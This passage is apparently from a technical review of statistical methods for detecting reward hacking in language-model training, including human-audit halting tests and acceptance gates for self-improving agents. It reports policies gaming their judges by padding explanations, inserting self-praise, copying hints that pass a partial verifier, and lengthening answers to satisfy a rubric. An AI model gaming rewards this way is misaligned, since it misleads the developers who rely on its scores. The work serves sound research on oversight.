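The exploitation rate covers only new credits, while the gap Δ_t covers every criterion, including those the judge wrongly denies. A rate of 65% therefore does not mean a gap of 0.65.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 equally weighted criteria and credits 500, and the panel rejects 50 of those. If the judge never wrongly denies a criterion, the gap is 0.05. At the next checkpoint the judge credits 20 more, and the panel rejects 13 of them. The exploitation rate is 65%, but the gap grows only to 0.063. If the judge also drops 13 of its old wrong credits, the rate is still 65% and the gap stays at 0.05.

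The rate is therefore a better guide to what training currently rewards than to how far the judge can be trusted overall. A developer who wants to use it to decide when to halt training would need a separate tolerance, and auditors would have to grade the same prompts at successive checkpoints.

### When the rubric is the problem

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. In the strong-judge medical run, three models grading with the rubric preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the starting policy's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

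The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and only 9% concerned errors or content to avoid. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational because they did not retrain with a different rubric.

If physicians audit with the same rubric as the judge, they will mostly agree with it. The gap then stays small and doesn't trigger a halt, even if the answers get much worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. For part of the sample, the developer could instead, for example, show a physician the current answer and the starting policy's answer to the same prompt, in random order, and ask which is better. The null hypothesis is that physicians prefer the starting policy's answer at most half the time. If they preferred it 78.4% of the time, the best constant bet would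 reach a wealth of 20 after about 18 comparisons.

No people made these comparisons, so it is uncertain whether physicians would agree with the models' judgments. The preference for the starting policy was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

### Biases planted in the judge

Wang and colleagues know the gap in their runs because they planted the biases in their judge. One model scores each answer, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains the planted feature. The gap between the training reward and the first model's score is therefore the average bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with four planted biases each, and the policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs.

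They date the onset of hacking to the first step where both the smoothed gap and the feature's frequency in high-scoring answers pass set thresholds. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means good answers were more likely than bad ones to contain the feature.

| Dataset | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
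| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | A set format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Policies tended to learn a feature sooner if it already accompanied good answers, presumably because training reinforced both together, but six runs are too few to establish this as a rule. The policy that learned self-praise on HealthBench did so late, yet its benchmark score still fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after. The same training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4.

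A constant bet is slow to detect a gap that appears late in training, because it loses wealth until then. With ten audits per iteration, a tolerance of 0.05, a bet of 0.5 and no disagreements before step 478, the developer would need nearly 3,000 further audits to detect a gap of 0.20.

### Runs with an exact reference

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a program can compute the true reward. The policy explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data. The program can check all 124,416 possible requests and find each smallest set of features that settles the decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites the features that matter and no others.

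The runs trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several faulty judges. The model's true reward before training was 0.731. Selection error is the chance that a judge prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. Where the table gives two rewards, they come from two random seeds.

| Training judge | Selection error | Average error in judge's score | True reward after training |
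|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 0.193 | Too high | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision word | 0.453 | Too high | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 15% | 0.192 | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.066 | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
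| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | Too low | 0.865 |

The judge in the second row cannot penalize irrelevant features, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. One answer late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision. At the end of the first run, the judge scored held-out explanations at 0.940 and the program scored them at 0.667, a gap of 0.273.

The run with the judge that checked only the decision word ended with a slightly larger gap, about 0.29, but for a different reason. The judge gave nearly every explanation full marks from the start, so in 137 of the 150 steps the policy had no score differences to learn from. A test with a tolerance of 0.10 would have justified halting both runs, but the developer would have had to read the audited explanations to tell which problem she had.

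Two other runs show where a test on the gap can mislead. The judge that misread features gave scores that were too low on average, so the gap was negative and gave no reason to halt, even though the policy ended worse than it began. The language model judge scored explanations at 0.884 before training, when their true reward was 0.731. That gap of 0.15 exceeds a tolerance of 0.10, but training against this judge worked about as well as training against the exact program, so a halt would have ended a useful run even though the judge's scores were too high.

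Selection error explains these results better than the gap does, because the training algorithm mainly uses the judge's ranking of answers. A developer could estimate selection error by sometimes sending physicians two answers to the same prompt. In the original experiments, harm was roughly proportional to selection error times the share of training steps from which the policy learned anything. The same selection error did 2.3 times as much harm when the judge scored too high as when it scored too low.

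These proportions are a poor guide for developers choosing a tolerance. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and models, the judge that rewarded padding led to a lower true reward than the exact control in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the shortfall was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. Five planned attempts to explain this discrepancy failed.

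Mathematics problems also have an exact reference. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as a frozen judge for a stronger, Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy, which quickly learned to exploit it. When a second player criticized the policy's answers before the judge decided, the judge stayed accurate throughout training.

### Using audits to correct the policy

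Audits can change what the policy learns, as well as inform a halt. Moya and colleagues, who proved that a training log alone cannot reveal the gap, tested this effect on a model with half a billion parameters. The model's task is to replace six digits according to a table of rules, producing a twelve-digit answer. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Every prompt contains a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so a policy that copies the hint earns full reward for a wrong answer.

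Their correction works in four steps.

1. The policy gives eight answers to each of two prompts, and the verifier accepts or rejects them.
2. Each accepted answer goes to an audit with a known probability ρ. An audited error counts as 1/ρ, and everything else counts as zero.
3. From these values, the algorithm estimates which change to the model would make accepted errors more likely. It removes the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate.
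4. After the ordinary training update, it moves the model in the opposite direction.

The table shows results on test prompts after 20 rounds, averaged over five seeds. The verifier never rejects a correct answer, so the share of accepted errors equals the gap.

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | - | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
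| Corrected | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Corrected | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Corrected | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

At the lowest audit rate, the correction used an average of 72 audits per run. A simpler version that skips the removal in step 3 reached 96.1% at that rate, so the removal did not improve the final result, though it did raise correctness earlier in training.

This is an easy case for audits because the audit labels were always right and accepted errors were common enough from the start that 72 audits found plenty of them.

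The values from step 2 are inverse-probability-weighted gaps, so the developer could also use the same audits in a halting test if they average the values for each prompt before betting.

A developer can instead use new human labels to retrain the judge. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated this with a seven-billion-parameter model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, they had this model label pairs of answers from the latest policy, retrained a much smaller reward model on the labels and trained the policy again. The policy exploited the reward model less with each round, most of all when they kept the old labels alongside the new ones, but some exploitation remained after the fourth round.

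### When a test would have halted one run

The ordinary training run by Moya and colleagues suits an illustrative calculation because they report judge reward and correctness at the start and the end, and the gap for each answer is 0 or 1. Nobody applied a halting test to this run. The calculation assumes that the average gap grew linearly from 0.391 to 0.972 over the 20 rounds, and that the developer audits one answer to each of several fresh prompts per round, with an error level of 5%.

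The gap exceeds a tolerance of 0.10 before training starts, and about 17 audits of the starting policy would show this. To detect growth instead, the developer could set the tolerance at 0.50, about 0.11 above the starting gap. The gap first exceeds this tolerance in round 5.

In the table, the constant bet is 0.9 for the lower tolerance and 0.6 for the higher one. The last column assumes the developer knows the current gap and always makes the best permitted bet, so it shows the earliest halt she could expect in a typical run.

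| Tolerance | Audits per round | Halt with a constant bet | Halt with ideal bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | Round 4 | Round 4 |
| 0.10 | 16 | Round 2 | Round 2 |
| 0.50 | 4 | Round 19 | Round 16 |
| 0.50 | 16 | Round 16 | Round 12 |

At the higher tolerance, these halts come late. On the same straight-line assumption, correctness would already have fallen from 30% to between 5% and 15%. Quadrupling the number of audits makes the halt only three or four rounds earlier, because the gap stays just above the tolerance for several rounds after round 5. If all of the gap's growth had occurred in the first ten rounds, the halts would come five to seven rounds earlier.

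The run is unusually short and its policy changes very fast, so a run of several hundred iterations would leave more time to react. But the calculation supports auditing the starting policy thoroughly, because a starting gap of 0.39 is easier to detect than later growth, and a developer who tests only for growth would miss it.

### Stopping after two declines

A simpler approach is to monitor quality directly. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a training job after two consecutive declines in its evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. The rule is meant for companies that run many customers' jobs on shared hardware.

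The EvalStop experiments used a simulator and did not train any models. In the main experiment, 80% of the jobs used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 60% of those, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, while in the rest it kept rising. Of the jobs that EvalStop stopped, 98.3% were in the declining group. It stopped 99.3% of the declining jobs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped every RLHF job at a fixed point wrongly stopped 64.5% of the healthy jobs.

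These rates depend on scores continuing to rise in healthy runs. If a policy's quality is constant and its measured scores vary only by independent noise, any three successive scores have a 1/6 probability of being in falling order. The chance of at least one such sequence is 52% over six evaluations and about 97% over twenty. EvalStop has no anytime guarantee, so a developer who checks a stable policy often enough will almost certainly stop it by mistake.

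Mahmoud and colleagues published HealthBench scores every 50 steps, which allows a small check of a stopping rule on real runs. Stopping after two consecutive declines in these scores would have been sensible in both the weak-judge medical run, which would have ended at step 300 with its best checkpoint at step 200, and the strong-judge run, which would have continued to the end. The same rule applied to the panel's rewards in the weak-judge runs would have stopped the medical run only at step 450 and never stopped the science run, although the science policy scored best at step 250.

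Each HealthBench score was an average over 1,000 answers. If each iteration had only ten physician scores, noise would produce many more false declines. EvalStop therefore suits a developer who has a cheap and accurate evaluation.

### The missing experiment

A search of research preprints from June 2025 onwards found no case of an anytime-valid test on human audits halting a training run. The search did not cover news reports or company websites, so such a case may exist. So far, the delays and savings described for using such a test during training come from calculations, simulations and replays.

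The nearest match was *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. During training, the developers regularly audited records of the agents' actions for reward hacking and used the findings to repair the training environments and restrict access. A separate grading agent also set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. That figure leaves out any hacks the grader missed, so it does not give an upper limit on the gap. Getting one would require people to score a random sample of the remaining records.

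## Sequential tests inside agents that update themselves

Researchers have also used anytime-valid tests in a different kind of loop, where an agent built on a language model tries to improve itself. A proposer, usually another language model, suggests a change to the agent's prompt, tools or code. An acceptance gate compares the changed agent (the candidate) with the current one (the incumbent) and keeps one of them. The next proposal starts from the version that was kept, so each decision affects what later tests measure, as in reinforcement learning.

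A halting rule tests the null hypothesis that the gap between judge reward and human-audited reward is within tolerance, and training continues until the audits provide enough evidence to reject it. An acceptance gate tests the null hypothesis that the candidate is no better than the incumbent, using the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on the same task.

A gate with too few observations usually keeps the incumbent, so it misses some good changes but does no new harm, whereas a halting rule with too few audits usually lets training continue, even if the policy is exploiting the judge.

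### The PACE gate

Most self-improving agents use greedy acceptance, keeping any change that raises the score on a small test set. *SAGE* (2026) points out that the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so this rule favours lucky candidates. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces the rule with a betting test. Candidate and incumbent attempt the same problems, and the test ignores any problem that both get right or both get wrong. Wealth starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 when only the candidate is right and by 0.5 when only the incumbent is. If the candidate is no better, it wins at most half of these disagreements on average, so expected wealth does not grow. The test accepts the candidate when wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the evaluation budget runs out first.

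The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the proposer edited only their system prompts. The gate used the same 40 grade-school mathematics problems in every round. A separate set of 120 problems measured true accuracy, and an accepted edit counted as a false acceptance if it did not raise accuracy on that set. In some runs the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it gave a large real gain. In the others no large gain was available, and random sampling made the agent's answers vary.

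| Setting | Greedy: acceptances per run | Greedy: share false | Greedy: change in accuracy | PACE: acceptances per run | PACE: share false | PACE: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | 0% | +57 points |
| Planted gain, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | 0% | +74 points |
| No large gain, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | -5 points | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
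| No large gain, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | -3 points | 0.3 | 33% | -1 point |
| No large gain, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | none accepted | 0 |

Greedy acceptance lowered the smallest model's true accuracy by 4.9 points. The 1.5B model lost 3.1 points on average, but its three runs varied too much for that to mean much. ZayxShawn also repeated the planted-gain test with error levels from 1% to 10% and with 20 to 80 problems. Between 33% and 53% of greedy acceptances were false, compared with none of PACE's.

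PACE did make false acceptances elsewhere. Each of the two 33% entries probably represents a single, false acceptance in three runs.

These results support requiring evidence before accepting a change more than they support anytime validity itself. In the planted-gain setting, an ordinary paired test with a fixed sample size also accepted exactly one change per run, accepted no false ones, and achieved the same gains. PACE's own advantage was that it needed about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance.

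PACE also had little chance of accepting a small improvement. If each comparison uses each of the 40 problems once, a candidate needs at least eight wins to reach a wealth of 20, which is a gain of 20 points. With a bet of 0.5, wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller gain of about 18 points, the gate captured 14 points on average.

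### From one change to a whole run

PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% for each candidate, but this limit does not cover the whole run. In *Evidence-Gated Research*, Guo (2026) simulated long runs in which no candidate was a real improvement, using a valid test for each candidate but not correcting for the number of candidates tested. By step 500, 99.9% of runs had accepted at least one candidate. If the tests were independent, an error rate of only 1.4% per candidate would produce that figure.

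Four designs set an error budget for the whole run. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of any false acceptance, and *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on that method in a system called SEA. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a gate called TRUST, which instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that are false. Guo's gate, EGR, also limits that share.

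| Gate | Null hypothesis for a candidate | What the budget limits | Assumption about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical Gödel Machines | No better than the incumbent | Chance of any false acceptance | New random draws after the candidate is final |
| SEA | No adequate gain after a correction for the shift it causes | Chance of any false acceptance, without a proof for the full loop | A known limit on how strongly edits shift the data |
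| TRUST | Worse than the incumbent by at least a set margin | Expected share of acceptances that are this bad | Reused items flatter a bad candidate by at most a set amount |
| EGR | Gain too small in at least one of several test environments | Expected share of acceptances that are false | New evidence after the candidate is final |

### Limiting any false acceptance

Wu and colleagues split the error level α into shrinking shares, as is done for restarted halting tests, and give the k-th test α/[k(k + 1)]. With α at 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the tenth gets 0.045%, which corresponds to a wealth threshold of 2,200.

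In one set of simulations, this whole-run budget produced a false acceptance in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% when every test had a 5% level. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, not harmful ones. In the setting with the largest gains and no path dependence, it accepted 5.0 useful changes per run instead of 5.4 and needed 20% more observations. The loss is worse for small gains. A test limited to 512 observations had a 29% chance of accepting a change with a mean gain of 0.10 at the 5% level, and a 4.6% chance at the level for the tenth test. Even the best possible test would have had less than a 15% chance at the tenth test's level.

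Wu and colleagues also prove that if the levels have a finite sum and the likelihood ratio from each test's evidence has a fixed upper limit, the expected number of acceptances is finite, even over an endless run. Such a gate eventually stops accepting candidates, unless later ones get more evidence.

SEA divides the budget in a similar way, giving the k-th edit a level proportional to 1/[k log²(k + 1)]. At a total of 5%, the first edit gets about 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.026%. Both versions of the agent attempt the same tasks, and the gate computes a lower confidence limit for the average gain. Because an edited agent also changes the data it will later see, the gate subtracts a correction,

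corrected limit = lower limit - s × W,

and accepts the edit if the result is above a small negative tolerance. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two versions' reward distributions, roughly how far one would have to move the rewards of one to match those of the other. The developer sets s, the assumed sensitivity of the data to edits.

This correction also penalizes real improvements, because W is never smaller than the difference between the two average rewards. If an edit raises every reward by 0.10, W is 0.10, and with s at 0.5 the gate subtracts half the gain. With s at 1 or more, the corrected limit cannot be positive. Sengupta treats s as a setting to choose, because the system has no guaranteed way to estimate it during a run. The safety of the full loop is left as a conjecture.

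The experiments provide little evidence about the gate. In the only run that used the gate by itself, on 52 software-repair tasks, it accepted no edits. That run solved 36 tasks and a control run solved 29, but both had the same effective configuration, so the difference can only be chance. The complete system ran without the gate, because a gated round took about 90 minutes, and it solved 34 tasks. It beat its comparison run on all five base models, so some of its improvement is probably real, but none of it came from the gate.

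### Limiting the share of false acceptances

A developer who expects many useful changes may tolerate a few bad ones. TRUST and EGR allow this by raising the error level after each acceptance. In TRUST's main experiments, the budget was 30% over 30 rounds, so the default level started at 1% (a wealth threshold of 100). After three acceptances, it was 4% (a threshold of 25). A language model can give promising candidates a larger share of the budget. Its mistakes do not affect the guarantee, because it sets the share before the test begins.

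TRUST also uses a weaker null hypothesis, that the candidate is worse than the incumbent by at least 10 points. Rejecting this null shows only that any loss is smaller than 10 points. Five accepted changes could each lose 9 points, for a total loss of 45, and none would count as a false acceptance. Wu and colleagues describe earlier research on the same problem in medical prediction models, under the name bio-creep.

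The measured results were much better than this worst case. Gao, Qi and Cui tested the gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two models and five runs each. The table averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model, and counts every accepted change that did not improve the agent.

| Gate | Final gain | Acceptances without improvement |
|---|---|---|
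| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

The two versions of Wu and colleagues' gate accepted a total of three changes across all runs. TRUST gained more than PACE in all six combinations, but its lead over greedy acceptance is small and could be chance. Greedy acceptance ended slightly ahead of PACE even though nearly half the changes it accepted were useless, which suggests that missing real improvements can do as much harm as accepting false ones. But greedy acceptance was less stable than TRUST, with its largest drop from an earlier peak averaging 5 points, compared with 0.05.

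EGR requires a candidate to improve in every environment the developer names in advance. It runs a betting test in each environment and uses the smallest wealth. If the candidate fails to improve in one environment, the smallest wealth cannot exceed the wealth from that environment's valid test, so the developer does not have to divide the error level between environments. In 5,000 simulated runs of 20 steps, EGR made no false acceptances. Testing the environments one after another and stopping at the first failure used 56% less evidence than testing them all, and led to the same decisions.

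### When every round uses the same test set

Reusing a test set can undermine all these budgets. Once the proposer has adapted to past results on the test problems, a new candidate may do better on them than on unseen problems, so the test's betting wealth can grow even when the candidate has no real advantage.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a method called REUSE, which tells the proposer only whether the gate accepted each candidate. Suppose there are eight candidates per round and the gate has accepted two before round 10. There are 36 ways to place two acceptances in nine rounds and 64 ways to choose the accepted candidates, so there are 2,304 possible histories. The test set can influence the next candidates only through this history, so for any one history those candidates are fixed independently of the test set and an ordinary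 test is valid. REUSE divides the error level among all possible histories.

With a total significance level of 5%, the level for one comparison falls from 0.16% in round 1 to about two in a billion in this case. The required evidence grows only logarithmically as this level shrinks. With 10,000 test items and two versions that differ on 10% of them, the smallest improvement REUSE can reliably detect rises from 1.2 to 2.0 points.

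Sun and colleagues had a language model revise a classifier over 200 rounds, in 30 runs that reused a test set of 2,000 items. Greedy acceptance made 75 false acceptances out of about 390. A fixed-sample paired test at 5% per candidate made 4 out of about 190, and REUSE made none out of about 96. The average gain was 7.0 points with greedy acceptance, 6.5 with the paired test and 7.0 with REUSE. With 10,000 items, all three rules gained about 7.2 points, so the stronger guarantee had almost no effect on the gain. REUSE uses most of its error level in the early rounds, which probably suited a task with large early gains.

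TRUST allows the proposer more feedback but has to assume a limit on how much reuse can improve a bad candidate's apparent score difference. The default limit is 2 points, and Gao, Qi and Cui give no way to estimate the true figure. In one of their settings, removing the correction raised the share of useless acceptances from 10% to 23%.

The problem is smaller for human audits of judge reward. Physicians have to read every answer a new policy writes, even to an old prompt, whereas an answer key can score any number of new answers with no further human work. Reusing prompts therefore saves no physician time, and new prompts are usually easy to get. If the developer draws new prompts for each audit, as she should for the halting test anyway, she can look at every score and let it influence training.

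A developer can still make the same mistake when choosing between checkpoints. Guo simulated a developer who tests 64 variants, picks the one with the strongest evidence and uses that same evidence to accept it. With a threshold of 20, in 3.8% of trials she accepted a variant that was no real improvement, compared with 0.05% when she chose the variant beforehand. Testing the chosen variant on new data lowered the rate to 0.06%. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, also need independent validation data for their acceptance rule. Their rule accepts a change only if it improves the validation score by a set margin and keeps the model family below a size limit.

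### When a judge's score opens the gate

None of these experiments used human scores to decide what to accept. Most used answer keys or simulated scores. Many tasks have no answer key, so a developer might let a judge score both versions. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for self-improving personal agents, compared its judge with two people on 48 samples. The judge's score was within 0.25 of their average on 69% of samples, while the two people were that close to each other on 98%.

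Random errors of this kind only slow the gate, but a bias that the candidate exploits can make it accept a worse policy. In the earlier run, judge reward rises from 0.50 to 0.80 while human-audited reward falls from 0.45 to 0.40. If the paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, a well-tuned betting test on the judge's scores would accept the final policy over the starting one after roughly 15 prompts. More data would only make the acceptance more certain, because judge reward has in fact improved.

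Guo's main simulation has the same structure. Candidates could improve in a development environment in ways that made them worse in an audit environment. One gate had a valid error budget but tested only the development score. On average, 62% of its acceptances were false, meaning that they did not improve both scores. By the simulation's formula, the starting system had an audit score of about 0.55. The final audit score was 0.49 with the development-only gate and 0.64 to 0.66 with EGR.

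A developer can screen candidates with the judge and have physicians score only those that pass. She can use any screening rule, because the guarantee comes from the physicians' scores, which she collects afterwards. Candidates that exploit the judge will pass the screen easily, so she cannot relax the human test for a candidate just because the judge scored it highly.

### Gating a training run with human audits

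Reinforcement learning changes the policy in much smaller steps than a prompt edit does. If judge reward rises by 0.30 over 400 iterations, the average gain per iteration is less than 0.001, far too small for a human-scored gate to detect. Even testing widely spaced checkpoints requires many human scores. Suppose physicians pass only the new policy's answer on 15% of prompts and only the old policy's on 10%, a gain of 5 points. With the best bet, 0.2, a single test at the 5% level needs about 600 prompts and 1,200 physician scores. With PACE's bet of 0.5, the test's wealth would shrink.

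The developer could instead apply the gate's default to the gap. She would freeze the policy every 50 iterations and continue only if new audits showed that the gap was below the tolerance. In the earlier example with an unbiased judge and a tolerance of 0.05, one test took about 270 audits. Dividing a 5% error level among eight checkpoints raises the threshold from 20 to 160 and the number of audits per checkpoint to about 460. The total of about 3,700 is close to the 4,000 audits in the running case.

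This arrangement stops training when the evidence is weak, so it protects against exploitation better than a halting rule with the same number of audits. But it also stops many harmless runs. A checkpoint with a gap of 0.04, which is within tolerance, could need about 10,000 audits to pass. A developer might therefore use it only where continued exploitation would do serious harm, and use the halting rule elsewhere.

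She also has to avoid bio-creep, in which small permitted increases in the gap add up across checkpoints. If she only tests whether each checkpoint's gap is less than 0.05 above the previous checkpoint's, eight increases of 0.04 would pass and raise the gap by 0.32. Comparing every checkpoint's gap with a fixed tolerance, or with the gap of the policy before training, prevents this.
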